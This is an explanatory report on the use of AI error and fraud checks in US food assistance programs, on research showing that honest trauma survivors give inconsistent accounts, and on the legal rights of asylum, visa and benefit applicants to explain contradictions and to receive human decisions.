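Other states are using AI to look for mistakes in the cases themselves, largely because these will soon cost them money. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* puts the national payment error rate at 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law, most states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits. Blake cites a Brookings estimate that 35 states would be affected at 2025 rates. *Dozens of states could face new costs because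 of high error rates* (Lieb, 2026) reports that cost sharing begins in October 2027 and that nine states had rates low enough to be exempt.

Michigan's bill could be about $300 million. McClallen (2026), in *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*, reports that the state's SNAP payment error rate nevertheless rose from 9.53% to 9.89% between 2024 and 2025.

CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026) reports the administration's claims about fraud alongside an error rate of almost 11%, which is easily confused with fraud. The error rate is the share of benefit money paid above or below the correct amount, and Lieb attributes most of it to mistakes. A household may forget to report a change, or a worker may enter a monthly wage as a weekly one. Underpayments also count, although people rarely lie to receive less. If a state overpays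 one household by $50 and underpays another by $50, it has $100 of errors, even though its total spending is correct.

The payment error rate also leaves out people whom a state wrongly turns away. If a family should receive $250 a month and gets $300, the error is $50. If a nervous worker rejects the family, it loses $250, but none of that counts towards the rate. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) makes the same point about wrongful refusals, citing Brookings. A separate measure covers these refusals, but the payment error rate determines a state's share of the costs. States therefore have a financial reason to be suspicious of complicated but genuine cases.

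Michigan's unemployment agency had its own financial stake. The fund that held penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from little more than $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million by late 2016, according to Michigan Public.

### What the new error checks have found

Michigan's health department now uses the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA, to check SNAP cases before approval. It combines AI with fixed rules to find possible errors and inconsistencies, and runs on Google's Vertex AI platform. The department says its eligibility specialists make every decision.

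David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that MiCARA had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. Reports differ on how many cases accounted for the $150,000 in potential payment errors. Blake links the amount to all 17,500 reviews, or less than $9 per case, while Michigan Public reports that the tool found it in about 1,500 cases, or $100 per case. Michigan Public's account is closer to Knezek's testimony and is probably right. These were potential errors, and the state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that turns out to be correct.

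Nevada spent about $1 million on a tool from the software company SAS that scores potential errors by risk so that workers can start with the highest-risk ones. SAS says the tool helped caseworkers identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. At that rate it would cover its cost in about eight months, although most of the savings go to the federal government until cost sharing begins. Nevada says nobody has been wrongly denied or had benefits delayed as a result, which is encouraging, but the state has not published the checks behind that claim. SAS's figure also covers only overpayments, and a tool aimed at accuracy should also find families who get too little.

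West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects it to be fully running by early 2027, so it has no results yet. Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning to find errors. After that approval, in August 2026, seven members of Congress wrote that they were concerned about the choice and called the technology relatively unproven.

Knezek also told the senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud". SAS advertises its product as a way to reduce errors caused by either honest mistakes or deliberate fraud. A state should keep the two apart, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases contain an error, and 10 of those errors are deliberate. A tool flags 80% of the cases with errors, whatever the cause, and 20% of the correct ones. Half of the 320 flagged cases contain an error, so the flags would help a worker with limited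 time choose which files to reread. But only eight, or 2.5%, involve fraud, so a flag is a very poor basis for accusing someone.

Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that the rarity of fraud also makes good detectors hard to build, because programmers have few reliable examples to work from. The British voice-analysis trials had a related problem, since the councils' checks could show that a claim was incorrect but not that the claimant had lied.

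In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, requested the state's records on the tool. The group wants to know how well the AI handles complicated applications and those from people whose first language is not English, and whether Michigan got federal approval before using it. Under the 2025 memo, AI that flags cases for extra review would normally need that approval.

Amanda Renteria, head of the non-profit Code for America, suggests trying such tools in small counties first and watching for sharp falls in the number of eligible people, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). This would catch a serious fault but miss a tool that wrongly denies benefits to one family in 200. To find such errors, a state could ask experienced workers to review a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases, without telling them which were flagged,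 and then call every family in the sample that was refused benefits.

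## Studies of why truthful applicants contradict themselves

Several of the programs described so far flag applicants whose answers do not match, a test that works only if honest people give consistent accounts. Human officials often apply the same test. *Untested assumptions* (Herlihy and Turner, 2015), a review of the psychology behind asylum decisions, reports that looking for contradictions between accounts was the most common rule of thumb in a study of Swedish migration officials.

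### Thirty-nine refugees with no reason to lie

*Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (Herlihy, Scragg and Turner, 2002) tested this assumption on refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia. Britain had admitted them under United Nations group programmes, so they had not needed to describe persecution to get asylum, and they had nothing to gain by inventing a story for the researchers.

Jane Herlihy interviewed each refugee twice through an interpreter, 3 to 32 weeks apart. The refugees chose one traumatic and one non-traumatic event and answered 15 set questions about the traumatic event, such as its date, and similar questions about the other. They also rated each detail as central or peripheral to the experience. At the second interview they answered the same questions. Of the 43 people who started, 39 finished.

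The researchers calculated a rate for each person:

Discrepancy rate = (changed or new details in the second interview) ÷ (details given in the first interview)

The refugees averaged 0.32 discrepancies per detail in their first account. At that rate, a refugee who gave 50 details the first time would produce about 16 discrepancies. Individual rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.65. No refugee's two accounts matched completely, so a program that flagged any change would have flagged all 39.

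The rate includes details that people added as well as contradictions. Some changes may have come from the interpreting. Others were matters of degree. One man first said the military police "slapped" his group around and later said the group was "badly beaten". The researchers suggest that his mood may have differed between the interviews. They could not check which version of an account was nearer the truth, so the study measures how stable the accounts were, not how accurate.

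Among refugees with high scores for post-traumatic stress, discrepancies rose with the time between interviews (a correlation of 0.70), but this pattern did not appear among those with low scores. Herlihy and colleagues had not predicted this and accept that it could be a chance finding. The Bosnians were also older than the Kosovans and waited an average of 159 days between interviews, compared with 29, so part of the effect may reflect differences between the two groups. If the effect is real, long delays between asylum interviews can make highly traumatised applicants seem less honest than others.

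Details that the refugees considered peripheral changed more often than central ones. This result is fragile too, because among the 27 Kosovans alone it was borderline on one statistical test and not significant on another.

### Later studies, including some that found stable memories

A later attempt to repeat the study did not find the same pattern, but it had only seven participants, as Herlihy, Jobson and Turner (2012) point out in their review *Just Tell Us What Happened To You*. Larger studies have used a cruder method. They give people a list of traumatic events, ask which ones they have experienced, and repeat the exercise later:

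| Participants | Time between surveys | Share whose reports changed |
|---|---|---|
| 59 Gulf War veterans | About two years | 88% |
| 376 Bosnian refugees | Three years | 99% |
| 280 hospital workers in Beirut | Roughly one and a half to two years | 72% |

These percentages are high partly because changing one answer is enough to count as inconsistent. Some questions also call for a judgement. Veterans most often changed their answer about whether they had faced an extreme threat to their safety, according to the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies (ISTSS). As many people switched from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes".

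The Beirut figures come from El-Jamal, Al Barathie and Karam (2026), in *Inconsistency in trauma reporting*. After the August 2020 port explosion, they twice asked staff at a nearby hospital about traumas from before it. The second time, 102 people reported more kinds of trauma, 100 reported fewer and 78 reported the same number, so 72% changed their count. The true share of changed reports is probably higher, because someone who dropped one event and added another counted as unchanged. Staff who had become depressed between the surveys were more likely to add events, although the estimate is very imprecise.

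El-Jamal and colleagues call the increases "exaggeration", but nobody checked whether the events had happened. A worker who kept quiet about childhood abuse in the first survey and reported it in the second would have counted as exaggerating. An official who treats the first account as the true one makes the same assumption.

Other research has found traumatic memories to be fairly stable. The review by Herlihy and colleagues describes a study of 49 volunteers whose memories of traumatic events were more consistent than their happy ones, both three months and several years later. These volunteers may have had more opportunity to talk through their experiences, which helps people form a coherent account. It would therefore be wrong to assume that trauma always disrupts memory or causes every contradiction in a traumatised person's account.

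### How an honest account changes between tellings

Evans Cameron (2010) explains in *Refugee Status Determination and the Limits of Memory* that people rebuild an event from fragments, general knowledge and guesswork each time they recall it. They rarely store dates and usually work them out from clues. One concentration camp survivor remembered arriving in late autumn, so he settled on November or December, but the camp's records showed that he had arrived in July. An applicant who works out a date from one clue when filling in a form and from another in the interview can honestly give two different answers.

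People can misdate even dramatic events. Researchers questioned 13 people four to five months after they had seen a man shot dead, and ten gave the wrong month. People's estimates of how often they do ordinary things, such as writing cheques, are typically off by about half. In another experiment, participants photographed the events of a single day and then tried to put the pictures in order. They got 53% of the sequence right that evening and 36% two months later. People can make these errors without trauma or a poor memory. The errors are a particular problem for automated checks because dates, numbers and sequences are among the easiest things for software to compare.

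Memories of similar events also merge. Someone whom the police detained five times may remember what detention was like but not which beating belonged to which arrest. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers*, a review of clinicians' reports, describes a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo who compressed several years of separate events into a few months. Evans Cameron cites a criminal case in which four young people's memories of repeated sexual abuse could be checked against recordings and photographs. The recordings confirmed that their statements were truthful overall, but the four had no memory of 39% of the serious acts that the evidence documented.

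Fear can interfere with memory as it forms. In a study described by Herlihy and colleagues, an actor spent seven minutes with each visitor to a horror attraction in London. Afterwards, only 17% of the visitors with high anxiety picked him out from photographs, compared with 75% of those with low anxiety. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can later break a memory into disconnected images and sensations, which are hard to put in order. People with PTSD or depression also tend to describe the past in general terms, so an interviewer who asks about one arrest may hear only what arrests were like. Successful therapy may also change an applicant's account, because it aims to turn the fragments into an orderly story, which may no longer match the first statement.

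People add details as well as lose them when they retell an event. When people in one experiment described a childhood memory twice, two months apart, roughly 40% to 60% of the second account was new. Someone who starts searching their memory in an interview can keep searching after it ends. Evans Cameron adds that people who are asked the same question again often assume their first answer was unsatisfactory and offer more or different details. Repeating a question to test an applicant's consistency may therefore cause the changes that the program flags.

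The wording of a question also affects the answer. Students who had watched someone cross a lecture theatre gave the longest estimates when a researcher asked how long the person took to "walk" through it, and the shortest when the verb was "run". The wording of the same question on a form and in an interview can easily differ by more than one verb. Interpreters, transcripts and AI summaries can add further errors.

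### Why some facts come out late

In the survey of Bosnian refugees, 115 people reported in 1996 that they had witnessed rape, but none of them reported it three years later. They can hardly all have forgotten, so at least some must have decided not to mention it.

*Impact of sexual violence on disclosure during Home Office interviews* (Bögner, Herlihy and Brewin, 2007) covers what 27 refugees and asylum seekers in London said about their official interviews. Fifteen had suffered sexual violence and 12 had suffered or witnessed other violence. Most of the 27 had found it difficult to disclose personal information. Those who had suffered sexual violence reported more difficulty, felt more shame and were more likely to have dissociated (felt cut off from what was happening around them) during the interview.

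The study was small, and 17 of the participants came from a trauma clinic, so they may have struggled more than most applicants. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to find out whether participants had told the Home Office about the sexual violence. The findings help explain why someone might disclose a rape late, but they cannot show how often this happens or what share of late claims are true.

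People also withhold information for reasons other than shame. Professionals interviewed by the Helen Bamber Foundation (2023), a British charity that supports survivors of torture and trafficking, said that some applicants feared their traffickers or suspected that British officials were working with the government they had fled. Others felt guilty because they had betrayed or hurt someone. Some had answered a direct question in one interview that nobody had asked in the other. In *The texture of narrative dilemmas*, another study of British professionals, participants said that some people revealed traumatic events only after a long, trusting relationship, or once they had permission to stay, by which time the information could no longer help their claim.

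Long interviews can also distort answers. Eden, an Eritrean mother of three quoted in *I Will Experience This Trauma Over and Over Again*, had to answer more than 500 questions in Britain while separated from her children. She felt pressure to say what the interviewer wanted so that she could get back to her children. If she gave a different answer later, in calmer conditions, it would probably be more reliable.

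### Whether a frightened applicant would tell a machine more

An automated interviewer might make disclosure easier for someone who is ashamed to describe a rape to a stranger in person. It would do little for an applicant who fears the government, because the machine belongs to the government and records everything. It also cannot easily build the gradual trust that the British professionals described.

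Interviews with asylum applicants in Belgium give mixed evidence on whether an impersonal setting helps people disclose. *Victimization of Applicants for International Protection Residing in Belgium* reports that some participants first disclosed sexual violence to the research team, partly because they saw the research as objective. This suggests that a neutral, impersonal setting can help. But one of them, Majohoul, a 33-year-old man, said that the interviewer's professional manner had encouraged him to say more. The researchers were also human and had no power over his asylum claim.

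For the same reason, it would be risky to apply findings about volunteers who confide in a computer to asylum applicants, who may believe that a wrong word will lead to deportation rather than embarrassment. An agency could test whether the findings apply by randomly assigning willing applicants to a human or an automated first interview, then comparing what they disclosed with what they later told an independent clinician.

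### Applicants whom scripts and behavioural cues suit worst

Children often need more than one interview to give a full account. A bibliography by NCAC, an American child advocacy centre, summarises a study of children's testimony in which multiple interviews produced almost twice as much new information as single ones, including details of place and time, without more frequent contradictions. The researchers could not check the children's accuracy, but the result suggests that a single scripted interview would miss a lot of information and that later additions are normal.

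*Preserving the Past* found that an early interview improved what children with intellectual disabilities could recall after a delay. It also mentions fatigue and distress as reasons to stop an interview and continue another day, which a fixed script may not allow. Adults with a brain injury may need similar flexibility if they tire quickly or have lasting gaps in memory. An autistic applicant may take a question literally, or avoid eye contact whether or not the answer is true.

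Eye contact also varies between cultures. Herlihy and colleagues cite research in which white observers interpreted the ordinary behaviour of another ethnic group as a sign of lying. They also cite a review of 158 supposed signs of deceit, which found that 118 had no connection with it. Edinburgh Napier University's requirement that applicants look at the camera throughout could therefore disadvantage some honest students.

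Checking the content of an account avoids that problem, but software that rewards detail could mark down people from cultures that put the group before the individual, who tend to give shorter and less specific accounts of their own past. Languages also differ in their words for emotions. In *Asking the experts*, a South African study of eyewitness accounts, a participant said that some African languages have no word for depression, and that people may describe bodily symptoms instead. An applicant could truthfully answer "no" to a scripted question about depression and later describe sleeplessness and chest pain to a doctor.

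The language of the interview can also change the account. Russian-English bilinguals told more individualistic stories in English than in Russian, and expressed stronger emotion when they described an event in the language they had spoken at the time. An applicant who completes a form in English and then speaks through an interpreter may describe the same arrest rather differently.

### Whether liars are less consistent than honest people

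Officials can fairly reply that liars contradict themselves too. For contradictions to be useful evidence of lying, however, liars must produce more of them than honest people do. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pooled 52 studies with about 4,370 participants to find out. It measured the gap between liars and truth-tellers with a statistic called g, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The last column below converts g into a probability, assuming that scores in both groups follow a normal curve with the same spread:

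| What the researchers compared | g | Chance that a random liar is less consistent than a random truth-teller |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a single statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's statements on different occasions | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by members of a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

Across repeated interviews, liars were about as consistent as honest people. Evans Cameron gives the usual explanation that liars try to remember what they said last time, while honest people try to remember what happened. Both tasks are hard. If liars and honest people are equally likely to change an answer, flagging changed answers does not help identify liars. For example, if 2% of all applicants are lying, then 2% of the flagged applicants are lying.

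Interviewers can make it harder for liars to repeat the same story. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, the researchers asked focused questions, some about peripheral details, discouraged delay and did not warn participants that there would be a second interview. Liars gave less consistent and more evasive answers than truth-tellers. But quick questions about minor details, asked long after the event, are also likely to draw inconsistent answers from an honest applicant with PTSD, so the method would need testing on such people before anyone used it in asylum interviews.

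The large effect for outside evidence supports comparing statements with records. The effect was strongest when interviewers revealed the evidence late or gradually, presumably because liars could not adapt their stories to it. But experimenters usually know that their evidence is correct, while an agency may be relying on an old address or, as in Michigan, on averaged wages.

Honest people also misremember facts that are on record. When American researchers compared crime victims' accounts with police files, 20% of the dates were wrong. If an applicant gives five dates, each with an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one conflicts with an accurate record is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Records are better for checking facts that an honest person is unlikely to forget, such as whether they have ever lived in a certain country.

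### What an inconsistency can still show

CREST's *When does inconsistency matter*, a guide from a British security research centre, distinguishes between details that someone omits from a second account, details they add and those that contradict the first account. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* cites an experiment that checked each kind against the facts. Consistent details were 95% accurate, omitted ones 93% and added ones 87%. Contradictory details were rare and 49% accurate.

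The low figure for contradictions is unsurprising, since two conflicting versions can seldom both be right. An official therefore has good reason to doubt a date or a name that has changed, and to look for other evidence of it, but the change does not show that the applicant lied or that the rest of the account is false. CREST notes that asking about a contradiction may well produce a plausible reason for it.

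A change in a central part of the story seems more serious than a change in a minor detail, and British guidance from 2011 told officials to expect applicants to recount the central elements "in a broadly consistent manner". Honest people's central memories do appear to be more stable than their memories of minor details, but the official and the applicant may disagree about what was central. One witness to a shooting, who said she had concentrated on the victim's body, described his wounds and position accurately but got his clothes completely wrong.

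A contradiction about a central detail is stronger evidence of lying only if liars produce more of them than honest people do. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* found that peripheral contradictions were no better than central ones at separating the two groups, and the pooled analysis recommends that future studies measure them separately. Until they do, if an applicant changes the place of an arrest, an official knows that one of the two places is probably wrong but has little basis for estimating the chance that the arrest never happened.

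## Legal rights to an explanation, a reply and a human decision

Asylum applicants in the EU, the United States and Britain can usually demand a chance to explain a contradiction before an official relies on it. Americans who already receive benefits have similar protection. Visa applicants abroad and travellers at a border have much less protection. AVATAR and iBorderCtrl questioned travellers. Most of this law predates AI and applies whether an officer or a program raised the suspicion.

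### Explaining a contradiction in an asylum claim

The European Union's Asylum Procedures Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1348* (2024), has governed asylum claims since June 2026. Authorities must offer applicants a personal interview before rejecting a claim on its merits. The interview must give applicants a chance to explain missing elements and "any inconsistencies or contradictions" in their statements. A 2013 directive already gave them the same right to explain.

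EU Law Analysis (2024), a legal blog, notes that recording the interview is now mandatory. If it is unclear what the applicant said, the audio recording prevails over the written report. Applicants can normally correct mistranslations and factual mistakes in the report before the decision. However, officials need not invite corrections if national law admits the recording or a transcript as evidence on appeal. Applicants can still read the report in time, but nobody has to go through it with them, so an interpreter's mistake might go unnoticed until after a refusal.

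The right to explain is also limited because it applies at the interview and covers contradictions in the applicant's own statements. If a program later compares the file with a database and finds a mismatch, the regulation does not expressly require a second interview. The applicant could still invoke the general right to be heard under EU law, but only if someone tells them about the mismatch before the decision.

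The US Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, held in *Matter of Y-I-M-* (2019) that a judge may rely on an inconsistency if someone has identified it and the applicant has had an opportunity to explain it at the hearing. The judge need not personally raise an obvious inconsistency.

The judge in that case read the file poorly. In 2023 a federal appeals court vacated the Board's decision in *Malets v. Garland*, which FindLaw publishes. Yevhenii Malets, a Ukrainian, had described attacks on 6 and 9 August 2014, but the judge found it unclear on which of those dates he was first attacked. The judge also faulted his application for omitting a trip to Hungary, although the application mentioned the trip in capital letters. Malets had testified to two months of outpatient treatment, first at a clinic and then at home. The judge treated this as a contradiction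 because Malets had attended the clinic for only five weeks.

The judge then refused to hear two priests who could have testified about Malets's religion, and criticised him for lacking supporting evidence. The appeals court held that he had not had a full and fair hearing. It also repeated an earlier ruling that applicants should have to meet the strict standard for excusing an inconsistency only where there is "something to explain away". A program that extracts dates from a transcript could easily make the same mistake about the two attacks, so an official has to confirm that a mismatch exists before asking anyone to explain it.

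Immigration judges also should not speculate about a person's motive instead of asking for an explanation. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviewed an immigration judge's finding that a woman had lied about living in California to get her case into the backlogged Los Angeles court. It held that the judge should have told her about the discrepancies over where she lived and let her explain them.

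British law reaches a similar result through the common-law duty of fairness. The leading modern example is *Balajigari*, a 2019 Court of Appeal judgment about skilled migrants who had reported higher earnings to the Home Office than to the tax authority. The Home Office had treated the discrepancy as dishonesty and refused their applications. The court held that before refusing an application for dishonesty, officials must tell the applicant what they suspect and give them a chance to respond. The case involved no AI, but agencies now use software for this kind of record matching.

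### Benefits and the cost of asking first

The American law on benefits begins with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The state must give them notice of its reasons, a chance to speak and to confront adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker. The court thought written submissions especially unsatisfactory when a decision depended on someone's truthfulness.

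Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, largely because those decisions rested on medical reports. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure is due:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

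An automated fraud flag does badly on the second factor. In the earlier food assistance hypothetical, a tool flagged 320 of 1,000 cases, of which 160 contained no error and only eight involved fraud. If the state stopped benefits of $250 a month in all 320 cases and took three months to restore them to the 160 households with correct files, those households would together go without $120,000 in the meantime.

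Suppose instead that a worker phones every flagged household first, at $30 per case, or $9,600 in all. Waiting a week for replies might cost the state up to about $9,300 in payments to the other 160 households, even if none of them was entitled to anything. The calls and the wait would together cost less than $19,000, and would be worth it if they prevented about 25 of the wrongful losses, or 16%. Courts do not apply the test as a calculation, and repaying a family later does not undo three months without enough food. But on these figures, it seems hard to refuse a hearing, or at least a conversation, on grounds of cost.

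The test can allow automation where nobody's honesty is in question. A record of a death is closer to the medical reports in *Mathews* than to the disputes in *Goldberg*, but an accusation of fraud is much closer to *Goldberg* because it depends on what the person knew and intended.

These rights are strongest for people already receiving benefits. The US Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection, though several lower courts have held that they do. In Europe, hearing rights in benefit cases come mostly from national law. British claimants can ask for a reconsideration and then appeal to a tribunal, so their main opportunity to reply may come after their payments have stopped.

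### Visa applicants abroad and travellers at a port of entry

A foreigner seeking to enter the United States for the first time has almost no constitutional right to a particular procedure. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that whatever procedure Congress authorises is due process for such a person. Returning permanent residents have stronger claims, and the court has applied the *Mathews* factors to them.

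The statute reproduced in vLex's *Inspection by immigration officers* lets officers require travellers to state under oath why they are coming and how long they intend to stay. If an officer concludes that a traveller without permanent residence has misrepresented a material fact, the officer can usually order removal without a hearing before a judge. This procedure, called expedited removal, dates from a 1996 law (Congressional Research Service, 2026). People who fear persecution can avoid immediate removal by passing a screening interview. A kiosk that wrongly flags a traveller as lying could do far more harm to a tourist in this procedure than to an asylum applicant in court, because the tourist might have only a few minutes to respond.

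American courts rarely review consular officers' visa refusals, and the Supreme Court reaffirmed this limit in *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024). An applicant may learn which section of the law the officer applied without learning which answer caused the refusal.

In the EU, anyone refused a short-stay visa or turned back at the external border gets a standard form with reasons and can appeal, but appealing a refusal at the border does not give the traveller a right to enter while the appeal is pending. The reasons can also be too general to answer. For example, one box on the visa form states that the information about the purpose of the stay was unreliable. If a machine had flagged one of 16 answers, the applicant would not know which one to defend.

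In Britain, refused visitors generally cannot appeal unless human rights are involved. Students can ask for an administrative review, in which another official checks the decision for errors. Applicants can also ask a court to decide whether the procedure was lawful, but this is expensive, and the court does not normally grant the visa itself.

### How far an inconsistency may count

The US asylum statute gives judges unusually broad grounds for disbelieving an applicant. They may rely on any inconsistency or inaccuracy, whether or not it "goes to the heart of the applicant's claim". They may compare written and spoken statements "whenever made and whether or not under oath", and may consider demeanour. Read literally, the statute would have allowed a judge to disbelieve any of the 39 refugees in the memory study by Herlihy and colleagues.

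The statute also requires the judge to consider the totality of the circumstances, and courts have used this requirement to limit when inconsistencies can justify disbelief. *Malets* holds that a trivial inconsistency with no tendency to suggest fabrication cannot support disbelief. The Ninth Circuit repeated in *Feng He v. Pamela Bondi* (2025) that no fixed number of inconsistencies decides the matter either way. A program that recommended disbelief whenever it counted more than five inconsistencies would therefore fit poorly with American law, even if every inconsistency were real.

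Judges who follow the required steps still have wide discretion. In February 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld an immigration judge's finding that an applicant was not credible, because the judge had given specific reasons based on the record and had addressed the applicant's explanation. An appeals court asks whether the evidence reasonably supports the judge's view and does not decide for itself whom to believe.

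Statements taken at the border are particularly risky for applicants. In the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, an applicant named Singh admitted that his testimony differed from his border interview but objected that nobody had assessed the interview's reliability. The court had once required specific checks on such interviews, but the Board of Immigration Appeals has held that the 2005 credibility statute displaced them. If a kiosk recorded a traveller's "no" as "yes", as happened at Nogales, the answer could be used against the traveller years later as a prior inconsistent statement. Under the statute, judges must still consider the circumstances in which a statement was made, so the applicant could at least argue that the machine had recorded the answer incorrectly.

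Under European law, an applicant's unsupported word can be enough. A 2011 directive, in its chapter *Assessment of Applications for International Protection*, said that statements without documents needed no confirmation if the applicant met several conditions. Among other things, the applicant had to have made a genuine effort and given a coherent and plausible account, and their "general credibility" had to be established.

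The EU's Court of Justice considered that last condition in *X v International Protection Appeals Tribunal and Others* (2023). A Pakistani man had made a false statement in his Irish asylum application and later withdrew it. The court held that a false statement cannot by itself destroy an applicant's general credibility if he explains and withdraws it at the first opportunity. Officials must weigh it alongside his later conduct and the rest of his claim. The court also held that the authorities must obtain a medical report if there is evidence of mental health problems that may result from trauma and the report is necessary or relevant to the claim.

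Under that judgment, an applicant who admits a falsehood is treated more leniently than one who makes a minor slip under the American statute. However, the judgment interpreted older directives, and *Regulation (EU) 2024/1347* (2024) has since replaced the 2011 one, so courts have yet to settle how far the judgment still applies. The difference may also be smaller in practice, because Swedish officials, as described earlier, relied heavily on contradictions, and the new procedures regulation lets authorities fast-track claims that are clearly unconvincing because of "clearly inconsistent or contradictory" statements. A fast-tracked decision is due within three months instead of six, which leaves less time to find a document that would resolve the contradiction.

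Britain kept rules resembling the EU's conditions for undocumented statements, and its courts require officials to consider everything material. But for claims made since 28 June 2022, applicants have to prove on the balance of probabilities that they really fear persecution for a reason the refugee treaty covers, whereas a reasonable degree of likelihood used to be enough. A doubtful date can therefore harm a claim more than before. Under a 2004 statute, officials must also count certain conduct against an applicant's credibility, such as presenting a false passport as genuine.

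### The higher bar for a finding of fraud

Disbelieving an applicant is not the same as finding that the applicant lied on purpose. An official can reject an account as unproven without deciding why it was inconsistent. A finding of deliberate falsehood needs more, and its effects can outlast the application:

| Proceeding | What officials must find | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US asylum | A knowingly frivolous application, after a warning | Permanent loss of eligibility for immigration benefits |
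| US visa or entry | Fraud or wilful misrepresentation of a material fact | Inadmissibility for life, unless the government grants a waiver |
| US food assistance (SNAP) | An intentional violation, by clear and convincing evidence | Disqualification for one year, then two years, then for life |
| EU asylum | Intentional deception, after a full opportunity to show good cause | Fast-track procedure and rejection as "manifestly unfounded" if the claim fails |
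| British visa | Deception, on the balance of probabilities | Refusal and a ban of up to ten years |

In American asylum law, "frivolous" is a technical term that covers fabricated claims. Circuit Judge Murphy notes that people often call a finding of frivolousness an immigration "death sentence". In *Matter of B-Y-* (2010), the Board of Immigration Appeals required judges to find explicitly that the false parts were material and deliberately fabricated before ruling a claim frivolous. Judges may reuse facts they found when assessing credibility, but they must consider the applicant's explanations separately. An explanation too weak to make a story believable may still cast doubt on whether the applicant invented it.

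Asylum applicants may have lost some of their protection against being penalized for discrepancies they had no chance to explain. For applications filed before 11 January 2021, the federal regulation *Determining if an asylum application is frivolous*, published in the eCFR, requires that the applicant has had sufficient opportunity to account for discrepancies. For later applications, it requires no further opportunity if the applicant received the standard warning at filing. A federal court in California blocked the newer rules just before they were due to take effect, and it is unclear whether that order still stands in late 2026. If the newer text applies, an applicant could lose every future immigration benefit over a discrepancy that nobody had asked about.

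The SNAP standard is the most useful comparison for automated fraud flags. "Clear and convincing" is a stricter test than "more likely than not", and a state must meet it at a hearing or in court unless the household waives the hearing or signs a consent agreement. If only 2.5% of flagged cases involve fraud, as in the hypothetical example, a flag falls far short of even the lower standard. The state can still recover an overpayment without proving intent, so it can correct honest mistakes. MiDAS merged overpayment and fraud into one finding by treating wrong payments, and even a failure to respond, as fraud.

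The Court of Appeal held in *AA (Nigeria)* (2010) that a "false" representation in British immigration law means a dishonest one, not merely an incorrect one. The EU regulation treats clear contradictions and intentional deception as separate grounds for the fast track, and only deception requires intent and a full opportunity to show good cause. This distinction is less useful because the procedural consequences are much the same, so an official who suspects a lie could record a contradiction and avoid the harder finding.

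### A decision by a human being

The EU's asylum rules come close to prohibiting automated interviews. The procedures regulation requires "the staff of the determining authority" to conduct the personal interview, with temporary help from other trained officials when applicant numbers are high. Interviewers must be competent to take account of the applicant's background and vulnerability. An AI interviewer is not staff, so it could at most collect preliminary information or suggest questions.

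For other decisions, the main European protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards.

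Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, whereas Yang and colleagues use "automated decision-making" for any case in which a computer's advice contributes to an officer's decision. An agency might therefore hope to avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker click "approve".

The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a low score, and a lender refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company might have been accountable, since the lender did not know how the score was calculated and the agency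 had not refused the loan.

The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning should also apply to a government contractor that scores truthfulness. It might well cover a score that leads caseworkers to refuse nearly everyone marked as deceptive, though it probably would not have covered the iBorderCtrl score that a Hungarian policeman ignored.

Caseworkers who usually agree with the score might reach the same conclusions without it, so a high rate of agreement would not prove that the score determines the outcome. An agency could test this by comparing decisions made with and without the score. If refusals rose from 20% to 60% when caseworkers could see a "deceptive" score, it would be hard to argue that the human was making the decision. The court set no percentage, so a dispute would depend on evidence of this kind.

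In a 2025 judgment on another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of how their data led to the result, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. This requirement would be hard to meet for a lie detector like iBorderCtrl's, whose designers could not link a verdict to any particular movement of the face.

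Britain inherited Article 22 and relaxed it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since the changes took effect in February 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions automatically, but they must tell the person, allow representations and provide human intervention on request. These rules don't apply if a human had "meaningful involvement" in the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity and political opinion, which come up in most asylum interviews. A benefit decision based on wage records would have less protection.

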